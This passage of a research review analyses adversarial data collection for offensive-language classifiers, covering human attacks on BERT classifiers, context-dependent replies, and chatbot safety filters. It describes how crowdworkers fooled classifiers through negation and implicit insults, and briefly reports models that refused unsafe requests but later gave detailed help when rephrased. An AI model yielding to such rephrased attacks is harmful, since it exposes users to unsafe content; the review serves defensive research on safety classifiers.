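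The difference in thresholds is a more serious problem. Under the same bell-curve assumption, S3 would have caught between 11 and 14 of the messages at A1's false alarm rate. (The lower figure uses only the 900 safe utterances in the round 3 test, and the higher one uses all 2,700.) A1 would still be ahead by 8 to 11 messages, but that gap is close to what chance could produce in a sample of 100.

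### The fairness of filtered tests

The way A0 and A2 filtered the round 3 messages may have affected A1 and S3 differently. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of bias in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four existing tests of reasoning and common sense. For each model, they trained many small classifiers on its internal representations of the test items, removed the items that most of the classifiers got right, and scored all 18 models on the rest.

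Filtering with a strong model made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strictest filtering. Filtering also changed the ranking of the models. A model with the same pretrained base as the filter usually fell several places and never rose.

This bias probably worked against A1. All the classifiers started from the same pretrained BERT, but A2 had also trained on every adversarial message that A1 had. The filter removed whatever A2 could catch, and A1 could probably have caught many of the same messages. S3 shared only the Wikipedia comments with A2, so the filter should have removed fewer of the messages S3 could catch. A1 still did better than S3, which strengthens the case for adversarial messages.

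Other features of the test may have favoured A1. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more items whose labels were disputed by human annotators. If round 3 contains many doubtful messages, all labelled offensive, a classifier that flags more doubtful messages gets a higher score. The round 3 messages also came from the same attack task as A1's training messages, perhaps partly from the same workers. Some of A1's advantage could therefore come from having learned how people write in that task.

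Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same unfairness in tests that people had written to fool a model, but they had too few such tests for a firm conclusion. They recommend evaluating a range of models and not using the attacked model to measure how difficult a test is. Classifiers neither built on BERT nor trained on the collected data would better measure how difficult the offensive messages are.

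### A randomised study of question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran the kind of controlled experiment that the 2019 study lacked. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers either to write questions that would fool one of two language models or to write questions with no model involved. Everyone saw passages from the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia openings, wrote five questions per passage and received the same base pay. Those trying to fool a model earned an extra 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

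The researchers then built three training sets with equal numbers of questions about each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the model the attackers had targeted. The second contained random questions from the attackers, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a similar model, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set of about 11,300 questions.

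| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random attackers' questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (many questions need arithmetic) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

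Training on adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests, including DROP, whose makers had accepted only questions that models got wrong. It usually hurt on other tests. Training BERT on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training it on adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets. Adding the new questions to the original training data, which is closer to the 2019 procedure, reduced this disadvantage but did not remove it everywhere.

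One possible reason is that a model trained only on successful attacks gets few examples of common question types. Attackers aiming at BERT asked fewer questions about dates and people, which it seemed to answer well. Among the held-out questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. The offensive language classifiers had some protection against this because they were always trained on the Wikipedia comments as well. A3 did not lose recall on ordinary messages.

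Questions that fooled BERT were also usually less useful for training than a random sample of questions from the same attackers. Kaushik and colleagues therefore suggest that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. If the same holds for offensive messages, the 2019 procedure discarded useful data. Workers made about 7,000 unsuccessful attempts (calculated from the pass rates), and adding a sample of them to the training data would have tested this without requiring any new messages.

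Kaushik and colleagues say the 2019 study found that adversarially trained models were harder for people to fool than models trained on ordinary data. That overstates the result, since workers never attacked S1, S2 or S3, the models trained on ordinary data.

### What changes over twenty rounds

In the 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues, a third group of workers wrote statements about the same ten passages without any model. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers checked the labels. The researchers kept every statement whose label these workers confirmed, including those that had not fooled the model.

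With help from five other researchers, they also wrote a separate test of roughly 1,000 statements covering many kinds of reasoning. They did not use a model to select the statements, so the test was more neutral than any of the 2019 adversarial sets.

Training on ordinary statements gave the best accuracy over the first four rounds, but training on adversarial ones gave better accuracy later. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against a continually retrained model reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, whose accuracy was therefore about 79% (calculated). The model trained on attacks against an unchanging model scored between the two. The 84.4% result was significantly better, statistically, than both of the others, so retraining the target between attacks improved accuracy beyond what the attacks alone achieved.

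Wallace and colleagues attribute the eventual advantage of adversarial statements to their variety. The attacks on the retrained model had longer sentences, more complex grammar and fewer accidental clues to the right answer. A model may struggle to learn from a few hundred such statements, but thousands can cover much of what the task requires. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still judged a few of them better value than many ordinary ones.

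The 2019 experiments stopped after three single-turn rounds. At that point in this study, ordinary data was still doing better. The comparison is loose because the tasks and round sizes differ, but it suggests that A3's lower F1 on ordinary messages and Wikipedia comments might not persist after more rounds.

Twenty rounds of attacks improved the model's handling of passages it had trained on, with no clear benefit elsewhere. The neutral test that showed the long-run gain used the same ten passages as the training data. On two outside tests, the models from all three groups performed about the same as each other and the starting model.

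### Evidence from safety classifiers

Question answering and reasoning about passages are quite different from judging offence, but studies of hate speech and other harmful text rarely include a control trained on ordinary data. Vidgen and colleagues first had annotators attack a classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. That classifier was right on 60% of the separate HateCheck test. After three rounds had added about 31,000 entries, the final classifier was right on 95%. This is a large gain from relatively little new data, but the contrast sets and checked labels may account for part of it.

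*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) reports similar gains in German. Annotators produced 10,996 examples over four rounds, 42.4% of them hate speech, and training on these raised scores by 18 to 20 percentage points on both the new test and HateCheck. The gain on HateCheck is more informative because its items did not come from the same annotators. Both gains could come partly from having more labelled examples of any kind, because the comparison was with a classifier trained without the new data.

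Adversarial training does not always cause a decline like A3's on Wikipedia comments. Ziegler and colleagues found that it did not affect their injury classifier's performance on ordinary text.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the 2019 comparison for a safety classifier with human attackers. Recent systems tend to combine adversarial and ordinary data. *AprielGuard* (2025), a classifier for unsafe text and attacks on language models, has 327,714 training examples, about 28% of them adversarial (calculated). The adversarial examples include 21,076 safe ones, a category missing from the 2019 rounds. *CHILLGuard* (2026) describes a Chinese safety classifier whose developers repeat a cycle of attack and retraining, but a language model writes the adversarial examples.

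Labels remain a problem in adversarial data. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabelled part of WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for training safety classifiers, and changed 18.7% of the adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. The likely errors in the 2019 data are the opposite kind, safe messages labelled offensive. In either case, a controlled comparison would need equally reliable labels for adversarial and ordinary data.

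### Resistance to attack and detection in general

There is good evidence for the narrower claim that adversarial messages improve resistance to similar attacks. A3's lead over S3 on adversarial messages is too large to be due to chance and would probably remain after correcting for thresholds. A1's result on round 3 suggests that the benefit extends to later attacks, and the randomised study of question answering found the same pattern on adversarial tests written by other people.

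The 2019 results do not show that adversarial messages produce a better detector of offence in general. S3 had a higher F1 than A3 on both of the other tests, and A3 would probably have no advantage on them even if the false alarm rates were equal. Those tests cannot answer the question either, because one consists of messages like S3's training data and the other uses Wikipedia's definition of offence. A better test would use messages from real conversations, chosen without a classifier and labelled by several people.

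## Attacks that depend on the conversation

A reply that is harmless by itself can be hurtful as an answer to what came before. For their last round of attacks, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a ConvAI2 chat and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply that both A0 and A3 would mark as safe. Each session had five chats, and workers had two tries at each. The round yielded 3,000 offensive replies, as many as the three single-turn rounds together.

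A3 was trained only on single messages, and the paper calls it a single-turn classifier, so it presumably judged each reply without the rest of the conversation. Such a classifier can't reliably detect some attacks. The paper's example is "Yes, you should definitely do it!" as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" A classifier that sees only the reply can't distinguish this from the same words encouraging someone to learn the guitar, so it will flag both or neither.

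### What the workers wrote

The paper includes two of the workers' replies. In one chat, someone says they sometimes cook but prefer to read, and the worker answers "reading the menu doesnt count". In the other, someone mentions working at a gas station, and the worker answers "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station".

Neither reply contains an offensive word, and each is an insult only because of what the other person has just said. Both are also mild, and a friend would probably take the remark about the menu as teasing. It may still meet the workers' definition, which concerns a stranger met online, but Dinan and colleagues don't describe a second reviewer for these replies either. Two examples aren't enough to tell how many of the 3,000 were this mild.

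| | Single messages, round 3 | Replies in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| With a listed obscenity | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| With "not" | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Average characters | 45.7 | 36.6 |
| Average tokens | 9.3 | 7.8 |

Workers scored much better than in round 3, although A3 had trained on more attacks than A2. Dinan and colleagues explain that workers could now often "suggest something offensive rather than say something offensive outright". The word counts fit this explanation. Profanity was as rare as before, but "not" appeared half as often, perhaps because the chat gave workers an easier way to fool the classifiers than negation.

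The replies were also about 20% shorter than the round 3 messages. Dinan and colleagues attribute this to the context, which lets people express an offence in fewer words. But harmless replies can also be short because they don't have to repeat what they are about. The paper gives no average length for the safe replies, so readers can't tell whether the offensive ones were any shorter.

### A score and a pass rate that do not fit together

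According to the paper's appendix, 76.8% of the messages in this round passed both classifiers. A3 alone flagged 17.7%, and both flagged 4.1%. The two-try formula came close to the scores in all three single-turn rounds, but for this round's pass rate it gives a score of about 4.7, not 2.89.

Unequal chances on the two tries can't close the gap. With 2.89 successes per session and a pass rate of 76.8%, a session would contain

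$$\frac{2.89}{0.768} \approx 3.8 \text{ messages},$$

but a worker who attempts all five chats sends at least five. If every worker attempted every chat, the pass rate could not exceed 58% (2.89 out of 5), and it could get that high only if nobody used a second try after failing. If everyone used their second tries, the limit would be about 41%, and equal chances on both tries would give 35%. None of these calculations is in the paper, which doesn't comment on the mismatch. Unfinished sessions, a misprint, or two figures that cover different sets of messages could each produce it, and nothing in the paper favours one of these over the others.

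The conversation made attacks easier whichever of these figures is correct, because 35% and 77% are both well above round 3's 18.3%. It is unclear how much easier, because the classifiers may have stopped about two thirds of the messages or less than a quarter.

### Marking the reply off from the chat

Dinan and colleagues then trained new classifiers on 2,400 of the offensive replies and 21,600 safe replies from ConvAI2. They also included the Wikipedia comments and both single-turn collections in the training data, and held out 300 offensive and 2,700 safe replies for testing.

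A classifier for this task has to judge only the last message, using the earlier ones as context. BERT takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so if the software simply joins the chat and the reply, the network has to infer where the reply begins. BERT's original training included next sentence prediction, in which it received two passages and predicted whether the second had followed the first in the source text. To distinguish the passages, the software added one learned vector to every token of the first and a different one to every token of the second. These vectors, called segment embeddings, can also mark the boundary between the chat and the reply.

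Dinan and colleagues used them to separate the history of the chat from the reply. If $w$ is the vector for a word, the network receives

$$x = \begin{cases} w + s_{\text{history}} & \text{for a word in the earlier chat} \\ w + s_{\text{reply}} & \text{for a word in the reply} \end{cases}$$

In the gas station example, "gas" occurs in both the history and the reply, and the network receives a different vector for each. It can then learn to treat the word as context in the history and as part of the message to classify in the reply.

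FastText has no such device and averages the words of the chat and the reply together. In the menu example, only 5 of the 42 words come from the reply, so the average mostly reflects the friendly chat.

### What the classifiers gained from the chat

To measure the effect of context, Dinan and colleagues trained each type of classifier with and without the chat. The scores are averages over five training runs.

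| Classifier | F1 with the chat | F1 without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 23.6 | 37.1 | −13.5 |
| BERT, no segments | 60.5 | 56.8 | +3.7 |
| BERT with segments | 66.4 | 59.0 | +7.4 |

FastText did much worse with the chat. Its score of 23.6 is not far above 18, the calculated score for flagging every reply. BERT improved with the chat, and improved more with segments. Both gains are larger than the usual variation between training runs. Without the chat, the segments have nothing to separate, so the two versions of BERT should score about the same, and the 2.2-point difference between them is probably noise.

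Even so, BERT reached 59.0 without the chat as input, so much of this data can be classified from the reply alone. Some replies may have been rude by themselves and passed A3 only because it misses much implicit offence. Others may have had wording typical of their source, since the offensive replies again came from attack workers and the safe ones from ConvAI2.

The paper doesn't give precision or recall for this test, but the two scores it does give are enough to estimate them. Let $C$ be the number of offensive replies that a classifier catches and $W$ the number of safe ones that it wrongly flags. Then

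$$F_{\text{offensive}} = \frac{2C}{300 + C + W}, \qquad F_{\text{safe}} = \frac{2\,(2700 - W)}{5700 - C - W}$$

and weighted F1 is one tenth of the first plus nine tenths of the second. Solving for $C$ and $W$ gives these rough counts, which rest on rounded averages:

| Classifier | Weighted F1 | Offensive replies caught, of 300 (estimated) | Safe replies flagged, of 2,700 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
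| BERT, no segments, without the chat | 90.6 | 200 | 200 |
| BERT, no segments, with the chat | 92.2 | 180 | 110 |
| BERT with segments, without the chat | 91.2 | 200 | 180 |
| BERT with segments, with the chat | 93.2 | 200 | 110 |

On this estimate, the chat helped BERT avoid false alarms but not catch more offensive replies. The paper's examples suggest a different benefit, because in them the chat reveals an offence that the reply hides. With a lower threshold, BERT might have caught more offensive replies in exchange for some more false alarms.

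Another, less welcome explanation for the fall in false alarms is that classifiers shown the chat may have learned to recognise natural continuations, a task close to the next sentence prediction that BERT was trained on. Each safe reply was the one the original speaker gave in that chat, while a different person, with a different purpose, wrote each offensive one. Dinan and colleagues could have checked this by having the attack workers write harmless replies to the same chats.

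### Comments that nobody wrote to exploit the context

Dinan and colleagues say in their abstract that offensive language in a conversation "critically depends on the dialogue context". But their workers were continuing a chat to get past classifiers, so the replies show what people can do with context when they try, not how often context matters in ordinary discussion.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested whether context changes how people label comments, using 250 comments drawn at random from Wikipedia's talk pages. One group of crowdworkers rated each comment by itself. A separate group rated the same comments with the discussion title and the parent comment (the one being answered) shown. The majority label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. With context, nine labels changed to toxic and four changed to harmless.

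Only 16 of the 250 comments were toxic in context, and 9 of those had been rated harmless without it. Some of these changes must be ordinary disagreement, because different people rated the two versions, with three ratings for each. In a larger collection, which offers firmer evidence, raters marked 0.6% of 10,000 comments as toxic when they saw them alone, compared with 1.5% of another 10,000 they saw in context. Context therefore changed few labels overall on Wikipedia, but perhaps a large share of the toxic ones.

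Later studies found the opposite direction. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had five people rate each of 10,000 news comments with the parent comment in view, and compared their ratings with older ones made without it. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. One of their examples is "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile until one learns that the previous comment asked for the title of a film. (They present the fall as consistent with the 2020 study, but that study reported more toxic labels in context, not fewer.)

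Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, examined tweets that Menini and colleagues had labelled twice, with and without the preceding tweets. They chose this collection over the 2019 replies because its comments occurred naturally and were not written to break a model. One of the researchers reviewed all 1,070 tweets whose label differed between the two versions and found that context was needed to judge 55% of them. In another 31%, the raters had made a mistake in one of the two versions, and the remaining 14% were unclear with or without context.

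| Study | Comments | Labels that changed with context | More common effect of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 from Wikipedia | 5.2% | more toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 from news sites | 5.3% | less toxic |
| Anuchitanukul and colleagues | about 8,900 tweets | 12% | less toxic |

If 55% of the label changes among the tweets were genuine, about 6.6% of the tweet labels depended on context (a calculated figure). People judge most ordinary comments the same way with or without the conversation. Offence therefore doesn't generally "critically depend" on context, although some offensive comments do.

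Pavlopoulos and colleagues also tested whether context improves classifiers and found no consistent gain. In one of their methods, which was close to that of the 2019 paper, BERT read the parent comment and the reply as two passages. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. BERT scored between 73.5% and 75.9% without the parent comment and between 73.3% and 74.6% with it.

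This is weaker evidence against context than it may seem. Only 1.5% of comments were toxic, so each test set held about 30 toxic comments and BERT had at most about 90 to learn from (both calculated), compared with 2,400 offensive replies in 2019. Adding the parent comment raised Perspective's score from 79.3% to 81.9%, but in such a small test that gain could be due to chance. Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute this result to the rarity of comments that depend on context, and Xenos and colleagues later found support for that explanation. In their data, adding the parent comment clearly reduced Perspective's error, but only on comments whose human rating had changed by at least 20 percentage points with context. Over the whole collection, the unaffected comments hid the benefit.

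The 7.4-point gain in 2019 and the null result in 2020 are compatible because workers who had a chat to exploit wrote many replies for which context was useful, while random sampling found few. A moderator of a discussion page may lose little by judging each comment on its own, but a chatbot that did the same would have an obvious weakness for users who are looking for one.

### Replies selected because they need the context

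Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built DiaSafety, a collection in which every unsafe reply is unsafe only because of the message it answers. They gathered replies from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbots, and first had people judge each reply alone. Only the replies judged safe were then judged again alongside the message. The collection contains 6,311 safe pairs of message and reply and 5,181 unsafe ones.

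This requirement is stricter than the one in 2019. Dinan and colleagues gave workers a chat but accepted any offensive reply that got past the classifiers, even if a person would have found it offensive without the chat. They don't report showing the replies to anyone without the chat. Their released data would make this check easy because users can load the same replies with or without the chat.

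Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on DiaSafety with and without the message that each response was answering. The average F1 over the safe class and five unsafe categories was 84.0 with that message and 70.6 without it.

| Type of unsafe reply | F1 with context | F1 without context |
|---|---|---|
| Offends the user | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Ignores a risk to the user's health | 77.2 | 59.2 |
| Expresses a biased opinion | 66.0 | 48.6 |
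| Agrees with a toxic statement | 94.5 | 80.9 |
| Gives medical advice without qualification | 94.5 | 90.9 |

The scores without context are high for replies that people had judged safe on their own. The labelling method helps explain this in the last two categories, where software labelled replies by recognising agreement or advice in them. But people labelled the first three categories, and those replies alone still contained clues that classifiers could use. Similarly, the 59.0 from 2019 means that the replies differed detectably from safe ones. It doesn't prove that a person would have found them offensive without the chat.

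Sun and colleagues also suggest why a classifier may neglect the context it receives. If many of the unsafe replies in its training data are recognisable on their own, it can get most answers right without learning how a reply relates to the message before it. The 2019 data probably encouraged this, especially since the new classifiers also trained on large collections of single messages.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for AI companions, builds examples differently. It uses each unsafe conversation, up to and including the companion's first offending reply, as an unsafe example, and the same conversation cut off one reply earlier as a safe one. The two share nearly all of their history, so the classifier can't separate them by topic or source as easily as in 2019. It could still look only at the last reply, which differs between them. Ruling that out would require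 the same reply after two different histories, such as the gas station remark made to someone who has just mentioned a job at a bank.

### Whether newer models use the context well

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, consider it firmly established that context matters for understanding whether and why a post is toxic. Their raters read Reddit comments inside the original threads, usually about five comments long. Even with this context, agreement on whether an English comment was potentially toxic was only 0.35 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

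*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists studies in which giving classifiers article titles, usernames or earlier comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, and others in which added context had little effect or lowered performance.

Large language models can use background given in a sentence or two. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports that a short description of the video or post under discussion raised recall by an average of 12 percentage points. In a test set of 4,500 comments, GPT-4.1 missed 708 toxic ones with the description and 962 without it. One comment that every model had missed was "Why did they elect a sick person?" All of them flagged it when told that it referred to a politician who had struggled in an interview. Precision may have fallen as recall rose.

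Conversational context may be harder for models to use. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with human raters on news comments. When raters saw the parent comment, they were 3.36 times as likely to rate a reply toxic if it answered a toxic comment, compared with 2.48 times when they saw each comment alone. Showing the parent comment weakened this association for all seven models, so supplying context doesn't guarantee that a model will interpret it as people do.

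Yue and Vance also found that Claude Haiku 5.5 was more likely to wrongly flag comments that address someone directly. It flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no "you" or similar word, but 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so the model's labels showed discussions becoming more toxic as they went on, although the human labels did not. Giving the model the parent comment increased this error. Yue and Vance did not find the bias in dialogues between people and chatbots, which are closer to the 2019 task.

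*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that a text is toxic only when a particular audience in a particular situation perceives it as violating norms. Most research instead treats context as an extra input that may improve a prediction about the text. On the paper's view, raters who see a reply alone and raters who see the chat are answering different questions, so comparing F1 with and without context can't show which group is right. This view fits the self-harm example well but is less helpful for a plain slur, which raters can usually identify without knowing what came before.

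### A break and a fix without a repeat

Dinan and colleagues trained a new classifier on the conversational replies that got past A3, but nobody attacked it. The F1 of 66.4 comes from held-out replies written to fool A0 and A3, which had trained only on single messages. Workers might have found other weaknesses in a classifier that reads the conversation, as they did after each single-turn retraining.

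Dinan and colleagues also did not collect ordinary replies as a control for this round, so it is unclear whether training on the attacks improved the new classifier more than training on ordinary replies would have.

The task also let attackers write only the last message of someone else's polite chat. A real user writes half of the conversation and can build up to an offensive message over several turns. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models that discuss images, found that gradual attacks remain difficult for models to handle. Models often answered harmless early questions correctly and then failed to react when the conversation turned dangerous. Several refused an unsafe request but later gave detailed help when the user rephrased it as questions that looked legitimate on their own.

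Xu and colleagues returned to adversarial conversations in 2020 and let attackers build up to an offence over several turns. The attackers targeted a chatbot rather than a classifier, so the study did not provide the missing round of multi-turn attacks on a classifier.

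## What later classifiers scored on the same messages

Dinan and colleagues released their data through ParlAI, an open-source platform for dialogue research, so other researchers could test newer classifiers on the same held-out messages. Users can load the adversarial messages by round, the ordinary messages, and the conversational replies with or without the preceding chat. The release also includes two trained classifiers, one for single messages and one for replies in conversation.

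The released single-turn classifier may not be A3. Dinan and colleagues' release page describes the conversational classifier as "BERT-based" but the single-turn one only as "Transformer-based", and the sample training command starts from a network pretrained on Reddit. If the released classifier is not A3, that would explain why Xu and colleagues could not run the 2019 single-turn classifiers on new test data a year later and had to copy the classifiers' scores from the original paper.

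Xu and colleagues also describe 8,000 offensive examples in the ordinary collection and 16,000 examples in the adversarial one, but each collection has only 3,000 offensive messages. Each round has 8,000 training examples, including safe utterances, so the two figures may be the totals for one round and two rounds, but the paper doesn't explain them.

### A base model trained on Reddit

Xu and colleagues pretrained their own transformers, rather than starting from BERT, by having them predict hidden words in Reddit discussions. They then trained them on the Wikipedia comments and both collections from 2019. The table gives the models' F1 scores for the offensive class.

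| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary messages | Adversarial messages | Human–bot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 | not tested |
| 2019 multi-turn classifier | 81.2 | 89.0 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Reddit-based, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 90.7 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Reddit-based, 622 million parameters | 84.8 | 95.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| The same size, plus text labelled by a classifier | 83.1 | 94.8 | 80.0 | 61.5 |
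| The same size, plus human–bot attacks | 83.3 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

The smaller Reddit-based classifier scored 13 points higher than A3 on the adversarial test, and the larger one scored 18 points higher. On Wikipedia comments, where A3 had scored five points below A0, both new classifiers scored above A0's 83.4. They also scored above S3's 88.0 on ordinary messages. A3's lower scores on those two tests were therefore not an inevitable result of training on attacks.

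Xu and colleagues think the improvement probably came from the pretraining. Reddit users argue, tease and insult one another in informal language, which may have prepared the networks better for this task than BERT's pretraining text did. But the training data also differed. Xu and colleagues list the classifier with the 67.6 as having trained on the ordinary messages, although the scores are A3's and A3 had trained on none of them. The new classifiers thus had up to 2,400 more offensive chat messages to learn from. These extra messages may not explain much of the gain, since the 2019 multi-turn classifier had also trained on both collections and scored only 51.4. (That classifier had a different main task, however, which may have lowered its score on single messages.)

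The test may also have favoured the new networks. The classifiers that filtered its messages all started from BERT, as A3 did, and Phang and colleagues had found that such filtering tends to penalise models with the same base. The new networks may have caught some of the messages only because their weaknesses differed from BERT's.

The benefit of a larger network is less certain. The larger classifier beat the smaller one by 5.5 points on the adversarial test, but another classifier of the same size scored 80.0 after training on extra text that an earlier classifier had labelled. With only 300 offensive messages in the test, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call the gains from larger networks relatively small.

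These results suggest that BERT had not learned all it could from the data collected in the three rounds. Changing the base model and adding the ordinary messages raised the adversarial F1 from 67.6 to at least 80 without any new attacks. A team with a limited budget might therefore be better off retraining a stronger model on its existing data before paying for another round. But the new scores measure performance on old attacks, and workers never attacked the new classifiers with single messages.

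### Transfer to conversations with a chatbot

The last column of the table shows scores on conversations in which workers tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. This test has 2,598 utterances from both workers and chatbots, and 944 of them are offensive. Because so many are offensive, a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 53 (calculated), compared with 18 on the 2019 tests.

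The 2019 multi-turn classifier scored 48.3, below that baseline, so it must have missed many of the offensive utterances. The new classifiers scored about 61. The larger one did no better than the smaller one here, although it scored higher on the 2019 adversarial test.

Some of the difficulty may come from the two studies defining "offensive" differently. Workers in the chatbot study often asked probing questions, such as whether the bot would kill someone if nobody could see, and annotators could label a question offensive if it was inappropriate to ask. The 2019 workers had to write something offensive themselves, so their messages would have included few such questions for a classifier to learn from.

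Training on the human–bot conversations raised the F1 from about 61 to 80.8. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on single utterances, without the earlier conversation, and it scored 78.3. They concluded that the adversarial nature of the data mattered more than the context. Context added only 2.5 points, but the rest of the gain may not have come from using attacks, because the training conversations also shared their chatbots, task and labelling rules with the test. Training on ordinary human–bot conversations, labelled in the same way, would have separated these causes.

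Training on human–bot attacks did not help on the 2019 adversarial test either. The classifier trained on them scored 83.9, slightly below the 85.9 of the same-sized network trained without them. Each collection of attacks mostly helped classifiers detect attacks of the same kind.

### The classifiers as filters

Xu and colleagues also used the classifiers to protect Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot. A classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's planned reply. If it flagged either one, the bot instead suggested a new topic, chosen at random from 1,087 the researchers considered safe.

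Each version of the bot replied to the same 180 excerpts from adversarial conversations, and three people judged each reply. The table also shows how often the bots replied offensively when workers attacked them live, and how often the bots changed the subject in normal chats with people.

| Filter | Acceptable replies on the fixed test | Offensive replies under live attack | Changes of subject in normal chat |
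|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 29.4% | does not apply |
| 2019 multi-turn classifier | 78.2% | 22.4% | 4.9% |
| Smaller Reddit-based classifier | 87.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Classifier also trained on human–bot attacks | 94.4% | not attacked | 0.3% |

The 2019 classifier cut the number of unacceptable replies on the fixed test from about 81 to 39, although it had never been trained on conversations with a chatbot. The newer classifier reduced the number to 23, and training on human–bot attacks reduced it to 10. All of these counts are calculated. The most serious failures, replies that the judges thought most people would find unsafe, fell from 12.2% of replies without a filter to 8.4% with the 2019 classifier and 0.6% with the best one.

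The better filters also interrupted normal conversations less often. The bot changed the subject in about one reply in 20 with the 2019 classifier and about one in 330 with the best filter. When people compared conversations with the filtered and unfiltered bots, none of these three filters made the bot significantly more or less engaging. A classifier can therefore become better at stopping attacks without raising more false alarms, as A3 did.

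The fixed test may have been slightly easier for the 2019 filter than for the newer one. Xu and colleagues took 60 of the 180 excerpts from attacks on bots that their newer classifiers were protecting, but none from attacks on the bot with the 2019 filter. If workers adapted to the filter they faced, the fixed test understates the newer classifier's advantage.

The live results fit this explanation. The 2019 classifier removed about half of the unacceptable replies on the fixed test, but under live attack it lowered the offensive share by only about a quarter compared with no filter. The newer classifier's reductions were 72% on the fixed test and 66% under live attack (again calculated). Xu and colleagues warn against using the live figures to rank the bots, because the workers' skill and experience changed during data collection. The difference is still a reason to be careful with fixed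 tests, which cannot adapt to the classifier.

That caution applies most to the 94.4% figure, because workers never attacked a bot that used the best filter, just as they never attacked A3 with single messages.

### When real users replaced paid attackers

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), from a later project at Meta, studied conversations between members of the public and BlenderBot 3, a successor to the earlier chatbot. It compared the safety classifier the bot had used with an updated version also trained on messages from these conversations.

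| Test | F1 of the original classifier | F1 after adding real users' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with real users | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Human–bot attacks by paid workers | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary messages from 2019 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Adversarial messages from 2019 | 86.2 | 78.7 |

The original classifier did well on all four older tests but poorly on the new conversations. The poor result was partly due to selection, much like A0's zeros on the adversarial messages. The classifier had been running while people talked to the bot, so it had already missed any unsafe reply that reached a user. Xu and colleagues also note that real users can behave very differently from crowdworkers. The score of 51.4 doesn't separate these two causes, but it does show that high scores on the 2019 messages didn't guarantee good performance in use.

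The update nearly doubled the score on real users' conversations. Xu and colleagues write that performance on the public datasets "remains unaffected", but the F1 on the 2019 adversarial messages fell by 7.5 points. This drop is probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of test messages, but it could come from the particular training run or a different threshold, as with the messages that A1 caught and A2 missed. Scores on the other three older tests barely changed, so the drop was visible only on the adversarial messages.

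*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* also used the ordinary messages, as input to test how chatbots respond to offensive users. In 2023, Xu and colleagues used them to test models that rate the quality of a chatbot's replies. Models trained only on ratings from users, crowdworkers or both scored 79% to 90%, which the researchers took as evidence that the models had some ability to recognise unsafe messages. However, if the test kept its original mix of nine safe messages to one offensive one, a model that called every message safe would score 90%. Training on several safety datasets as well, including the 2019 messages, raised accuracy to more than 98%.

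### Large language models with a few dozen examples

*Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a large language model could learn the task from far fewer examples. It used two Google models, T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters and PaLM with 62 billion.

Mozes and colleagues adapted the models by prompt-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It puts ten extra vectors in front of each message, as if they were tokens, and training adjusts only these vectors. For PaLM, each vector has 8,192 numbers, so there are 81,920 numbers to train. They trained a separate set of vectors for each test, on examples that were half offensive and half safe. They repeated this with three random samples of examples and averaged the scores.

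For comparison, they also gave PaLM 6 or 12 labelled examples in its prompt, without training it further. The table shows their F1 scores on the same scale as the earlier ones.

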